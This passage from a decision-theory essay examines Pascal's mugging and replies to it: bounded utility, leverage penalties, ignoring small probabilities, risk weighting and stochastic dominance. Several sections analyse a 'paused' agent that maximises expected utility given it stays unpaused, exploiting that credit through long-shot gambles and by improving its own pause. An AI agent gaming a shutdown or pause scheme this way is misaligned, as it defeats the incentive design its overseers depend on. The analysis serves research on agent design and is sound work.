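The bound also has to be low enough. Bostrom's Pascal would give up one unit of utility for a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of the promised payoff, so a bound protects him only if it is below 10¹⁶ happy days, about 27 trillion years. With a bound of 10¹⁸ happy days, he could still hand over his wallet.

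The main objection is that an agent near its bound becomes extremely timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. An agent with a utility of 999 out of a possible 1,000 can gain at most 1, so it would turn down any improvement that came with more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling to 0.

This looks worst when the gains are lives. Suppose the utility of saving n people is

U(n) = 1,000 × (1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000,000)).

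The first billion people saved add 500 units of utility, the next billion 250, and so on. After ten billion, the agent's utility is about 999.02, and saving ten billion more would add only about 0.98, as much as saving the first 1.4 million did.

One reply is that the agent still prefers saving more people to saving fewer. Its utility function always rises, so it would save the second ten billion if doing so required no sacrifice or risk. Utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense describes how an agent trades one risk against another, and someone can believe that every life matters equally while using a bounded function for gambles. This answers the objection that the agent ranks outcomes wrongly, but it doesn't help much with the original complaint, because the agent will still leave ten billion people to die to avoid a small risk.

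One could instead raise the bound so that the curve flattens only at extremely large numbers of lives. If both the 1,000 and the billion in the formula are made a million times larger, the first few lives are worth the same as before, and the curve stays nearly straight up to many trillions of lives. But the probability below which no payoff can outweigh a sure good worth 1 falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Any increase in the bound that makes the agent less indifferent to large gains also makes it easier to mug.

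Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, don't think the mugging is good evidence for a bound on utility, because people's intuitions about large numbers are poor. In one experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Someone who can't feel the difference between those numbers may also misjudge a small chance of a huge reward. Russell and Isaacs look for an argument that doesn't rely on such reactions.

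### A lottery that is better than itself

They imagine a woman named Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Someone in another town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same odds, and to add $100. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid, so she was certain to be better off staying at home.

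Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the other person will visit Lin, tell her what her own ticket has paid, and then offer her the undecided ticket for $100. Lin knows she will accept no matter what she hears, but she now thinks this is a bad deal. So she pays $50 to avoid the visit, although she could have let him in and refused the offer.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that, for any question with a finite or infinite list of possible answers, if one option is at least as good as another given every answer, and better given at least one, then it is better overall. The ordinary sure-thing principle covers only questions with finitely many answers, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it also support the extended version. An agent that follows the principle doesn't choose a plan that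 is sure to do worse than another, or pay to avoid information. Doing either seems like a mistake however long the list of answers is. Someone who rejects those reasons in finite cases will not accept the extension either.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano shows the conflict more directly with a proof in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). The proof uses a dominance principle, which says that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better. Suppose the possible prizes go on forever, each more than twice as good as the one before, say 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The table gives a lottery over these prizes and a replacement for each one.

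| Chance | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | an even chance of 1, otherwise nothing |
| 1/4 | 1 | an even chance of 3, otherwise nothing |
| 1/8 | 3 | an even chance of 9, otherwise nothing |
| 1/16 | 9 | an even chance of 27, otherwise nothing |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement. An even chance of 3 is worth 1.5, which is better than 1, and an even chance of 9 is worth 4.5, which is better than 3. By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one.

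The new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 9 with probability 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, and so on. It pays nothing half the time. These are the same chances as in the original lottery, so the lottery would be better than itself, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive, but it does require the prizes to keep growing. If no prize can be worth more than 1,000, the sequence stops at 729, because nothing is more than twice as good. Replacing 729 with an even chance of the best outcome would give an expected value of at most 500.

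The conflict gets worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, and so on. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative sum, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if we leave the first term on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first term and every pair are positive, so the lottery seems better than nothing. An agent can avoid this contradiction only by denying that a mixture of bad lotteries must be bad, or that a mixture of good ones must be good.

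Allowing infinite utilities doesn't help, because no prize, finite or infinite, is worth exactly as much to Lin as her ticket. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum, but it can only pay a finite sum, so an infinitely good prize would be better.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, but notes that whether utilities are bounded depends on what people prefer, and people can't simply reject their own preferences. In the post's discussion, Christiano cited a LessWrong writer who wanted life without any upper limit and had said that "the utility function is not up for grabs". A reader doubted that people who say they have unbounded utility have connected that claim to how they make decisions. The proof partly supports this doubt, because an agent with such preferences over every possible lottery can't follow them consistently.

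Someone who insists on unbounded utility might say that infinitely valuable lotteries can't be compared, but then she couldn't prefer a version of such a lottery with an extra dollar in every outcome, or with twice the chance of every good outcome. Christiano suggests a more drastic option, to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty in decisions. Several readers preferred to keep probabilities and exclude the lotteries that cause trouble, either by allowing only finitely many outcomes or by requiring extreme outcomes to be sufficiently unlikely. Christiano found the first restriction hard to believe. If a child will face infinitely many possible decisions, each with a few outcomes, the parents' decisions about raising the child already have infinitely many possible outcomes.

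Bounded utility is enough to avoid these contradictions, but Russell and Isaacs show that it isn't necessary. In one example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park, or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park, and she uses the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary numbers can represent her preferences. She still satisfies the extended principle, because it rules out an endless sequence of prizes, each at least twice as good as the last, and she has only three outcomes.

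The impossibility results rule out preferences like Lin's, but not every preference for an extreme long shot. Maggie, for example, would give up the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. Ruling out her preference also requires continuity, which Russell and Isaacs don't regard as a requirement of rationality.

### Letting the probability fall as the promise grows

The second reply keeps utility unbounded but holds that larger promises should be less believable. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first. He gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of bringing back ten times the value of the wallet, but a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. Later, the mugger gets Pascal to name a single probability for any promise, however extravagant.

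The mugger stops gaining from larger promises only if the probability that he will keep them falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of units promised. If the probability were 1/√N, a promise of 10¹⁸ units would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept and an expected value of a billion units, so he would still gain by promising more.

Ordinary scepticism about complicated stories doesn't produce that kind of fall. Solomonoff induction, a common way to make Occam's razor precise, gives each hypothesis a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky grants that this may be enough if the mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ people, because a full description of the mugger and his home universe probably takes more than 332 bits, and 2⁻³³² is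 about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if he offers to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), the description would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to offset the payoff, and it can be far shorter than that because a short program can produce a googolplex, or even 3↑↑↑3.

For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. He would put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, so he could refuse Bostrom's mugger without any new principle.

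In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that the problem extends far beyond muggers. The paper considers computable utility functions, which are those a computer could calculate, and priors based on programs. Under such a prior, expected utilities converge to a finite value if and only if the utility function is bounded. Suppose the utility function is unbounded, and we list the programs in order. Their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate, but the largest payoff among the first x programs overtakes every computable function again and again as x grows. There are always further programs whose payoffs more than make up for their improbability, so the sum never converges.

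A commenter on Christiano's post gave a more intuitive explanation. A short program can pick a target utility at random and then search for an outcome that reaches it. This amounts to a St Petersburg game in whatever the agent values, and because the program is short, it must have an appreciable probability under the prior. Every choice the agent makes therefore includes some chance that the world works like this, even if the agent never meets a mugger.

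de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that choose whole policies and whose utility depends only on what they perceive. Such an agent can't use expected utility to compare any two policies. de Blanc lists several ways out. The agent's utility could depend on more than its perceptions, though the sums might still fail to converge. It could consider fewer hypotheses. Or its utility could be something no computer can calculate, such as the length of the shortest program that would reproduce its perceptions. That utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite. de Blanc thought that bounding utility might be simplest, because it guarantees convergence.

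The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different change, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so someone who doesn't yet know her place in the world should give herself only about a 1/N chance of being in that position. A promise to save N lives is then worth about N × 1/N = 1 life, and the mugger gains nothing by promising to save more.

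One life for five dollars is still a bargain, so the agent might pay. There is also an infinite number of possible promises, to save N lives, N + 1 lives, and so on. If each contributes one life to the total, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description, the probability is about 2⁻ᴷ/N, and each hypothesis contributes

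(2⁻ᴷ/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ.

With a suitable coding of the programs, these contributions add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply because the prior now depends on the size of the stakes as well as the length of the program.

### When the mugger offers evidence

The penalty creates the difficulty that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its name. (In the Harry Potter books, a muggle is a person without magic.) Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, then tears open the sky to reveal a console with a button. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the agent would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. A human eye sends the brain perhaps a megabit a second, so the agent can never believe the promise, whatever the mugger shows it. It would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of physics if the theory implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

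Yudkowsky found that the agent behaves more sensibly than its beliefs suggest. Suppose the sight of the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability then rises from 1/N to about 1,000,000,000/N, which makes the promise worth about a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. The value it places on the promise depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised.

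The penalty also doesn't prevent anyone from believing that very large things are at stake. Yudkowsky supposes that the 100 billion people who have lived on Earth could determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. On Hanson's reasoning, the prior probability of being in such a group is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around the room.

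Yudkowsky was still uneasy about an agent that hands over five dollars while giving the promise a probability close to 1/N. If the sky split open, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake and think again. He admitted that this is inconsistent with strict probability theory, but thought it acceptable for someone who can't work out everything that follows from their assumptions. He called his proposal weak and the problem "wide-open".

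A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post argued that the penalty makes it unlikely that one person holds the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others, but not that 3↑↑↑3 people exist, each facing an ordinary choice about what to eat. If their choices are correlated, even one person's choice of sandwich has enormous stakes. The penalty may therefore protect an agent from muggers without making its expected utilities finite in general.

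*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the penalty as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger but concedes that the agent might still take some long shots.

### Why neither reply stops the paused agent

A bound on utility stops an ordinary agent from giving up much for a tiny chance of a huge payoff, but it doesn't stop an agent that maximises E[u given unpaused], because the probability of the top outcome has already cancelled out.

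Suppose again that the best outcome is worth 1,000 and the worst 0. An agent can keep a sure good worth 1 or give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome, with 0 otherwise. On ordinary scoring, the gamble is worth 0.001, so the agent declines. If the agent receives quila's credit and can pause whenever it fails to win, the gamble scores 1,000, and it would score the same at odds of one in a trillion. The bound limits the size of the credit, but the agent is still indifferent to the odds.

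The compensated agent also loses the caution that an ordinary agent has near its bound. An ordinary agent at 999 won't accept more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin for any improvement, but the compensated agent would trade a sure 999 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1,000.

A bound does make some difference if the pause can fail. Let e again be the chance that the agent stays unpaused after a loss. The agent then gives up a sure good worth s for a chance p of the best outcome only if

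pB / (p + (1 − p)e) > s,

which means that p must be greater than se / (B − s + se). With s at 1 and B at 1,000, this gives the following limits.

| Chance that the pause fails, e | Smallest chance of winning worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the agent never pauses) | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | about one in a million |
| 0.000001 | about one in a billion |
| 0 | any chance above zero |

The first row shows the ordinary limit, s/B. Each improvement in the pause lowers the limit by almost the same factor, so an agent that can improve its own pause can undo most of the protection.

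Hanson's penalty fails for the same reason. If a promise of N units has a probability of 1/N, an ordinary agent with unbounded utility values it at 1. A compensated agent could hand over its wallet and arrange to pause unless the mugger delivers. If the pause never fails, the promise's score is N, and the mugger can raise N as much as he likes. If the pause fails one time in a thousand, the score rises toward 1,000 as the promise grows, though the agent will almost certainly end up paused and without its wallet.

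## Ignoring or discounting very small probabilities

Ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough, whatever they are worth, is an older reply than bounding utility or penalising huge promises. Unlike those replies, it changes the rule of maximising expected utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it for the St Petersburg game, which he had devised, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several ways to make this suggestion precise and finds a serious problem with each.

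### Where to put the threshold

In the simplest version, the agent picks a threshold t and ignores every outcome with a probability below t. The agent then calculates expected utility conditional on none of those outcomes happening. The compensated agent also gambles because of a conditional expected utility, but the condition is different.

The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold t at 1/10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within 24 hours, because he thought reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet used 1/144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. With Buffon's threshold, only outcomes within the first 13 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth about 13 ducats.

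The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014, arguing that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that we should ignore them, because otherwise we could needlessly end up poor and close to death. Monton's own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, so he would ignore the chance of 50 tails in a row and the chance that Bostrom's mugger will keep his promise, which Pascal put at one in 10 quadrillion. He would still give full weight to a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery.

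Monton thinks each person can choose a threshold. Kosonen finds this reasonable for someone's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is actually better. The choice matters a great deal because a gamble's value falls abruptly at the threshold. With Buffon's threshold, the dying person tempted by the devil would accept 9,205 swaps, each offering ten times as many years at longer odds. She would be as reckless as any fanatic up to that point, then treat the next ticket as worthless.

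Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists four objections to probability thresholds: they are arbitrary, they implausibly imply that the principles of choice change at some probability, they can make people ignore important outcomes, and they give bad advice or none when every option falls below them. The essay argues that a threshold based on evidence does better. Our evidence is usually too coarse to fix a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, so we sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero. This reasoning fits the mugger, whose chance of keeping his promise is a guess, but not a lottery with published odds, where the evidence supports a probability of exactly one in a million.

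### A lottery with only improbable outcomes

Suppose the threshold t is 0.00001 and an agent holds a ticket in a lottery with a million equally likely results. Each result wins a different prize, worth more than 100 and at most 101. Each prize has a probability of 0.000001, which is below the threshold. If the agent treats all these probabilities as zero, it assigns no value to a certain gain of more than 100. Rescaling the remaining probabilities can't fix this, because none remain.

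The agent could group outcomes together, most naturally by counting two outcomes as the same when it has no preference between them. But here it prefers each prize to the next smaller one, so this would not group any of them. Lowering the threshold until some prizes count would work for this lottery. But Kosonen points out that it would not work for a perfectly sharp dart whose exact landing point determines the prize, because the chance of hitting any given point may be zero.

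Another option is to group similar prizes into bands. If all the prizes from 100 to 101 form one band, its probability is 1 and the problem disappears. But the value of a gamble may then depend on how wide the bands are. Suppose another lottery has a 0.00002 chance of paying between 1 million and 2 million, with every amount equally likely. That chance is above the threshold and worth about 30 if the range is treated as one band, but it is worth nothing if the range is split into four equal bands, because each has a probability of only 0.000005 and falls below the threshold. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories that ignore improbable states cannot avoid this dependence on how one divides up the possibilities.

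The most promising fix is *tail discounting*. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a total probability of t at each end, however finely the outcomes are divided. In the million-ticket lottery, it ignores the ten smallest and ten largest prizes, and the rest still average about 100.5. In an ordinary lottery with one winning ticket in a million, it ignores the win, so no prize can make the ticket worth buying.

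### Improvements that make an option worse

Tail discounting also fixes a fault in the simple threshold rule that doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are divided. Under that rule, a free one-in-a-million chance of a fortune is no better than nothing. An agent can avoid this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that such an agent will still sometimes reject a free improvement.

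Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.03, a threshold set unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple. Ticket A pays 10 with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing. Ticket B is the same except that, in one case in a hundred, it pays 100 where A pays 10. B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the chance of winning 100 is below the threshold for both tickets, so the agent ignores that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It then values A at 10 × 0.5/0.99, or about 5.05, and B at 10 × 0.49/0.98 = 5, so it chooses A.

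Ignoring improbable states of the world, rather than improbable outcomes, can lead to circular preferences. For example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and an agent ignores any state with a probability below 0.02. The agent groups numbers into one state if each of the two options it is comparing has the same outcome for all of them.

- Option A pays 1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
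- Option B always pays 10.
- Option C pays 1,000 on number 1, and otherwise 1.

The agent prefers A to B, because numbers 1 and 2 together have a probability of 0.02, which is high enough to count, and A is worth 20. It prefers B to C, because it ignores number 1 and compares 10 with 1. But it also prefers C to A, because in that comparison numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, each too improbable to count, and on every other number C pays 1 and A pays nothing.

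Tail discounting avoids both results. It gives the two tickets in the first example the same value, about 5.1, and the tie-break then favours B. However, it doesn't always protect an agent from a mugger. If Pascal already thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to Heaven, an outcome as good as the mugger's promise no longer lies in the tail, so the promise counts. He could avoid this by valuing only the change each option makes to his existing prospects. Kosonen notes that such a method must sometimes prefer an option that another option stochastically dominates.

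Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary between situations doesn't solve the problem.

### Small risks that add up

Ignoring small probabilities causes a further problem when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose someone can save a minute by crossing a busy road, with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. If she ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, she ignores the danger every time. But crossing twice a day for 41 years adds up to a risk of about 3%, which she would not have ignored if she had faced it all at once.

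Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about sequences of decisions in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). As Kosonen reports, Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The woman at the road would then weigh the full 3% against all the minutes she would save. This answer is sensible for a daily habit but less helpful for someone who faces thousands of unrelated dangers.

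Risks can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, giving everybody a few seconds of excitement. The chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is negligible, but it will probably hit someone. If each person may ignore her own risk, the shot is better for each person, although it is clearly worse overall. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must give up the principle that whatever is better for each person is better overall. Kowalczyk's rescue-boat argument for long shots used a similar principle.

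### Paying for nothing

As Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument involves an otherwise rational agent who pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Kosonen applies one of Gustafsson's pumps to tail discounting and to a similar rule that ignores the largest gains and losses. The numbers below use the second rule, with a threshold of 0.02.

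The agent begins with a two-stage gamble. With probability 0.98, it receives $1. With probability 0.02, it faces a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs it $1,000,000 on tails. It therefore has a 0.99 chance of gaining $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000. The probability of the loss is below the threshold, so the agent ignores the loss and values the gamble at $0.99.

1. A trader offers to replace the gamble with an identical one that costs half a cent and that the agent can't change later.
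2. The agent considers what will happen if it refuses. If the coin toss comes up, the trader will offer to cancel it for free. By then the chance of losing $1,000,000 will be one half, far above the threshold, so the agent will agree to cancel.
3. Refusing therefore amounts to a 0.98 chance of $1 and a 0.02 chance of nothing, which the agent values at 0.98.
4. The agent values the trader's gamble at 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985. It accepts and pays the half cent.

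It now holds its original gamble minus half a cent, though it could have kept that gamble for free by refusing both offers. An ordinary maximiser of expected money would value the original gamble at about −$9,999, refuse the first trade and cancel the coin toss if it came up.

The agent has paid half a cent to give up the chance to cancel a coin toss that might ruin it, and losing that chance is worse than losing the half cent. It would do this no matter how large the loss on tails. With a more realistic threshold of 1/100,000 and the same payoffs, the most the trader could charge would be less than a thousandth of a cent, but he could charge more by making the prizes larger.

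An agent that measures everything from what it already has can avoid exploitation if it owns the gamble at the start, because it treats that gamble as its baseline and no longer prefers the trader's version. But Kosonen points out that the agent is still vulnerable if the trader offers it the original gamble instead.

Evaluating similar choices together, as Smith and Monton suggest, doesn't help here because the two offers are quite different. The agent could instead be *resolute*, meaning that it sticks to a plan as long as nothing unexpected happens. It would plan to refuse both trades and so avoid the fee. But if it reached the coin toss, it would have to accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000 when it could walk away for free. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view allows that, even for someone following a plan. An agent that ignored the loss would also choose the coin toss if it could fix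 its later choice in advance, so the problem remains even without a trader.

A defender could say that this only restates what it means to ignore a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, and that the example looks bad only because 0.02 is far too high a threshold. But the argument has the same structure at any threshold, and the loss can always be larger. The pump also gives no reason to return to unbounded expected utility. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utilities face money pumps too, as Lin did when she paid to avoid hearing what her ticket was worth.

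### Giving small probabilities less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory keeps every outcome but lets an agent give less weight to a small chance of doing better. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the value is

low + r(p) × (high − low).

Here low and high are the utilities of the two outcomes, and r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², and so count a chance of 0.001 as 0.000001 and a chance of 0.5 as 0.25.

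This makes long shots much less attractive. An ordinary agent would give up a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a 0.001 chance of anything above 1,000, but the cautious agent would need more than 1,000,000. For a one-in-a-million chance, the ordinary agent would need more than a million and the cautious agent more than a trillion.

But if utility has no upper limit, the agent will still gamble for a large enough prize. It prefers the gamble to a sure good v whenever the prize is above v/r(p), which is finite as long as r(p) is above zero. Making the agent more cautious only raises the prize required. The agent refuses every prize at a given probability only if r is zero there, which brings back the threshold. Setting r(p) to 0 below t and to p everywhere else gives the rule, related to tail discounting, that lost half a cent to the trader, at least when all the outcomes are gains.

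Caution also works in the mugger's favour if he makes threats, as Yudkowsky's original mugger did. Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The better outcome now has a probability of 0.999, so a cautious agent values its position at −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,000, or about −2. An ordinary agent would value it at −1, and would therefore give up less to avoid the threat.

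### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) starts from the intuition that taking an extreme long shot is rationally permissible but not required, and proposes that an option is permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it.

For example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The second ticket would turn out worse if the coin landed heads, but it stochastically dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Almost everyone accepts that an agent should not choose a dominated option, and both Buchak's theory and ordinary expected utility theory imply this. Tarsney makes the unusual claim that rationality requires only that agents avoid dominated options.

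This seems far too permissive. Under dominance alone, a rescuer doesn't even have to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 people to a 0.51 chance of saving ten, because the second option has the better chance of saving at least ten. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are always uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains. As in Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley, this *background uncertainty* can make one option dominate another when it wouldn't in isolation.

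Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty of the right kind will make the option with the higher expected value dominate, but that this takes much more uncertainty if the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The uncertainty must also trail off in both directions at least as slowly as a *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on each side.

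The Laplace case is simple enough to work out directly. Let s be the scale of the distribution, so that half the probability lies within about 0.7s of the centre. A chance p of a prize V, with nothing otherwise, dominates a sure good worth 1 exactly when

p × (1 − e^(−V/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and V is greater than 1. The bracket on the left is always below 1, however large the prize, so the left side can never reach p. The right side is close to 1/s when s is large. The agent therefore has to take the gamble only if p is greater than roughly 1/s and the prize is large enough.

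| Gamble, compared with a sure 1 | Left side when s = 1,000 | Right side | Must the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 chance of 10 | about 0.005 | about 0.001 | yes |
| 0.01 chance of 1,000 | about 0.006 | about 0.001 | yes |
| one-in-a-million chance of any prize | below 0.000001 | about 0.001 | no |

With s at 2,000,000, the one-in-a-million gamble also becomes compulsory once the prize is above about 1.4 million. Background uncertainty thus acts partly like a probability threshold, but the amount of uncertainty sets the limit, so nobody has to pick a number. Taking a long shot below that limit is optional, whereas a threshold would treat the long shot as worthless.

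The number of long shots this proposal lets people decline depends on how uncertain they are. Tarsney's argument about inhabited planets suggests that people may still be required to take chances as small as one in a billion, although they could remain free to refuse Bostrom's mugger. The proposal is also weaker for someone who cares only about her own money. She may know roughly how much she will have, and with so little background uncertainty, dominance lets her turn down even very good bets.

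Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value completely with dominance, because we could then judge how rational an option is only when one option dominates another. Sempere would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Tarsney's position is a little less extreme than this suggests, since the agent may choose either option when neither dominates. But a rescuer with little background uncertainty might still want to know that saving 1,000 people at even odds is better than saving ten at almost the same odds.

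### Dropping the win from the pause lottery

Whether a probability threshold stops an agent from buying a one-in-a-million ticket and pausing after it loses depends on when the agent applies the threshold. Suppose the ticket costs 1 and pays 500,000, the threshold is 0.00001, the pause never fails, and the credit is based on beliefs from before the draw.

If the agent ignores the possibility of winning before it calculates the credit, it loses and pauses in every remaining world. With no unpaused worlds to average over, the credit is undefined, as it was when Armstrong's correction divided zero by zero. If the pause fails one time in a thousand, some losing agents remain unpaused. They score −1, so the paused agent also gets −1, and the agent doesn't buy a ticket.

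Ignoring very small probabilities protects the agent only from tickets whose chance of winning is below the threshold. A ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 2 is above it. With a perfect pause, buying that ticket still has a compensated score of 1, although its ordinary score is −0.998.

If the agent calculates the credit first and applies the threshold afterwards, discounting changes nothing. Winning scores 499,999, and so does losing and then pausing. Dropping the one-in-a-million win leaves a 0.999999 chance of 499,999, which the agent rescales to certainty. Tail discounting gives the same answer because every outcome has the same score.

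The agent might also apply the threshold after setting aside the paused worlds and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the pause fails one time in a thousand, the win then has a probability of about one in 1,001, well above the threshold. The agent would ignore the win only if the pause failed at least about one time in ten.

The other two theories do no better once the credit is part of the utility function. With a perfect pause, a risk-weighted agent values the plan at 499,999, because it sees no risk and r(1) = 1. The plan scores 499,999 in every world and staying at home scores 0, so the plan dominates, and Tarsney's theory requires the agent to buy the ticket rather than merely permitting it.
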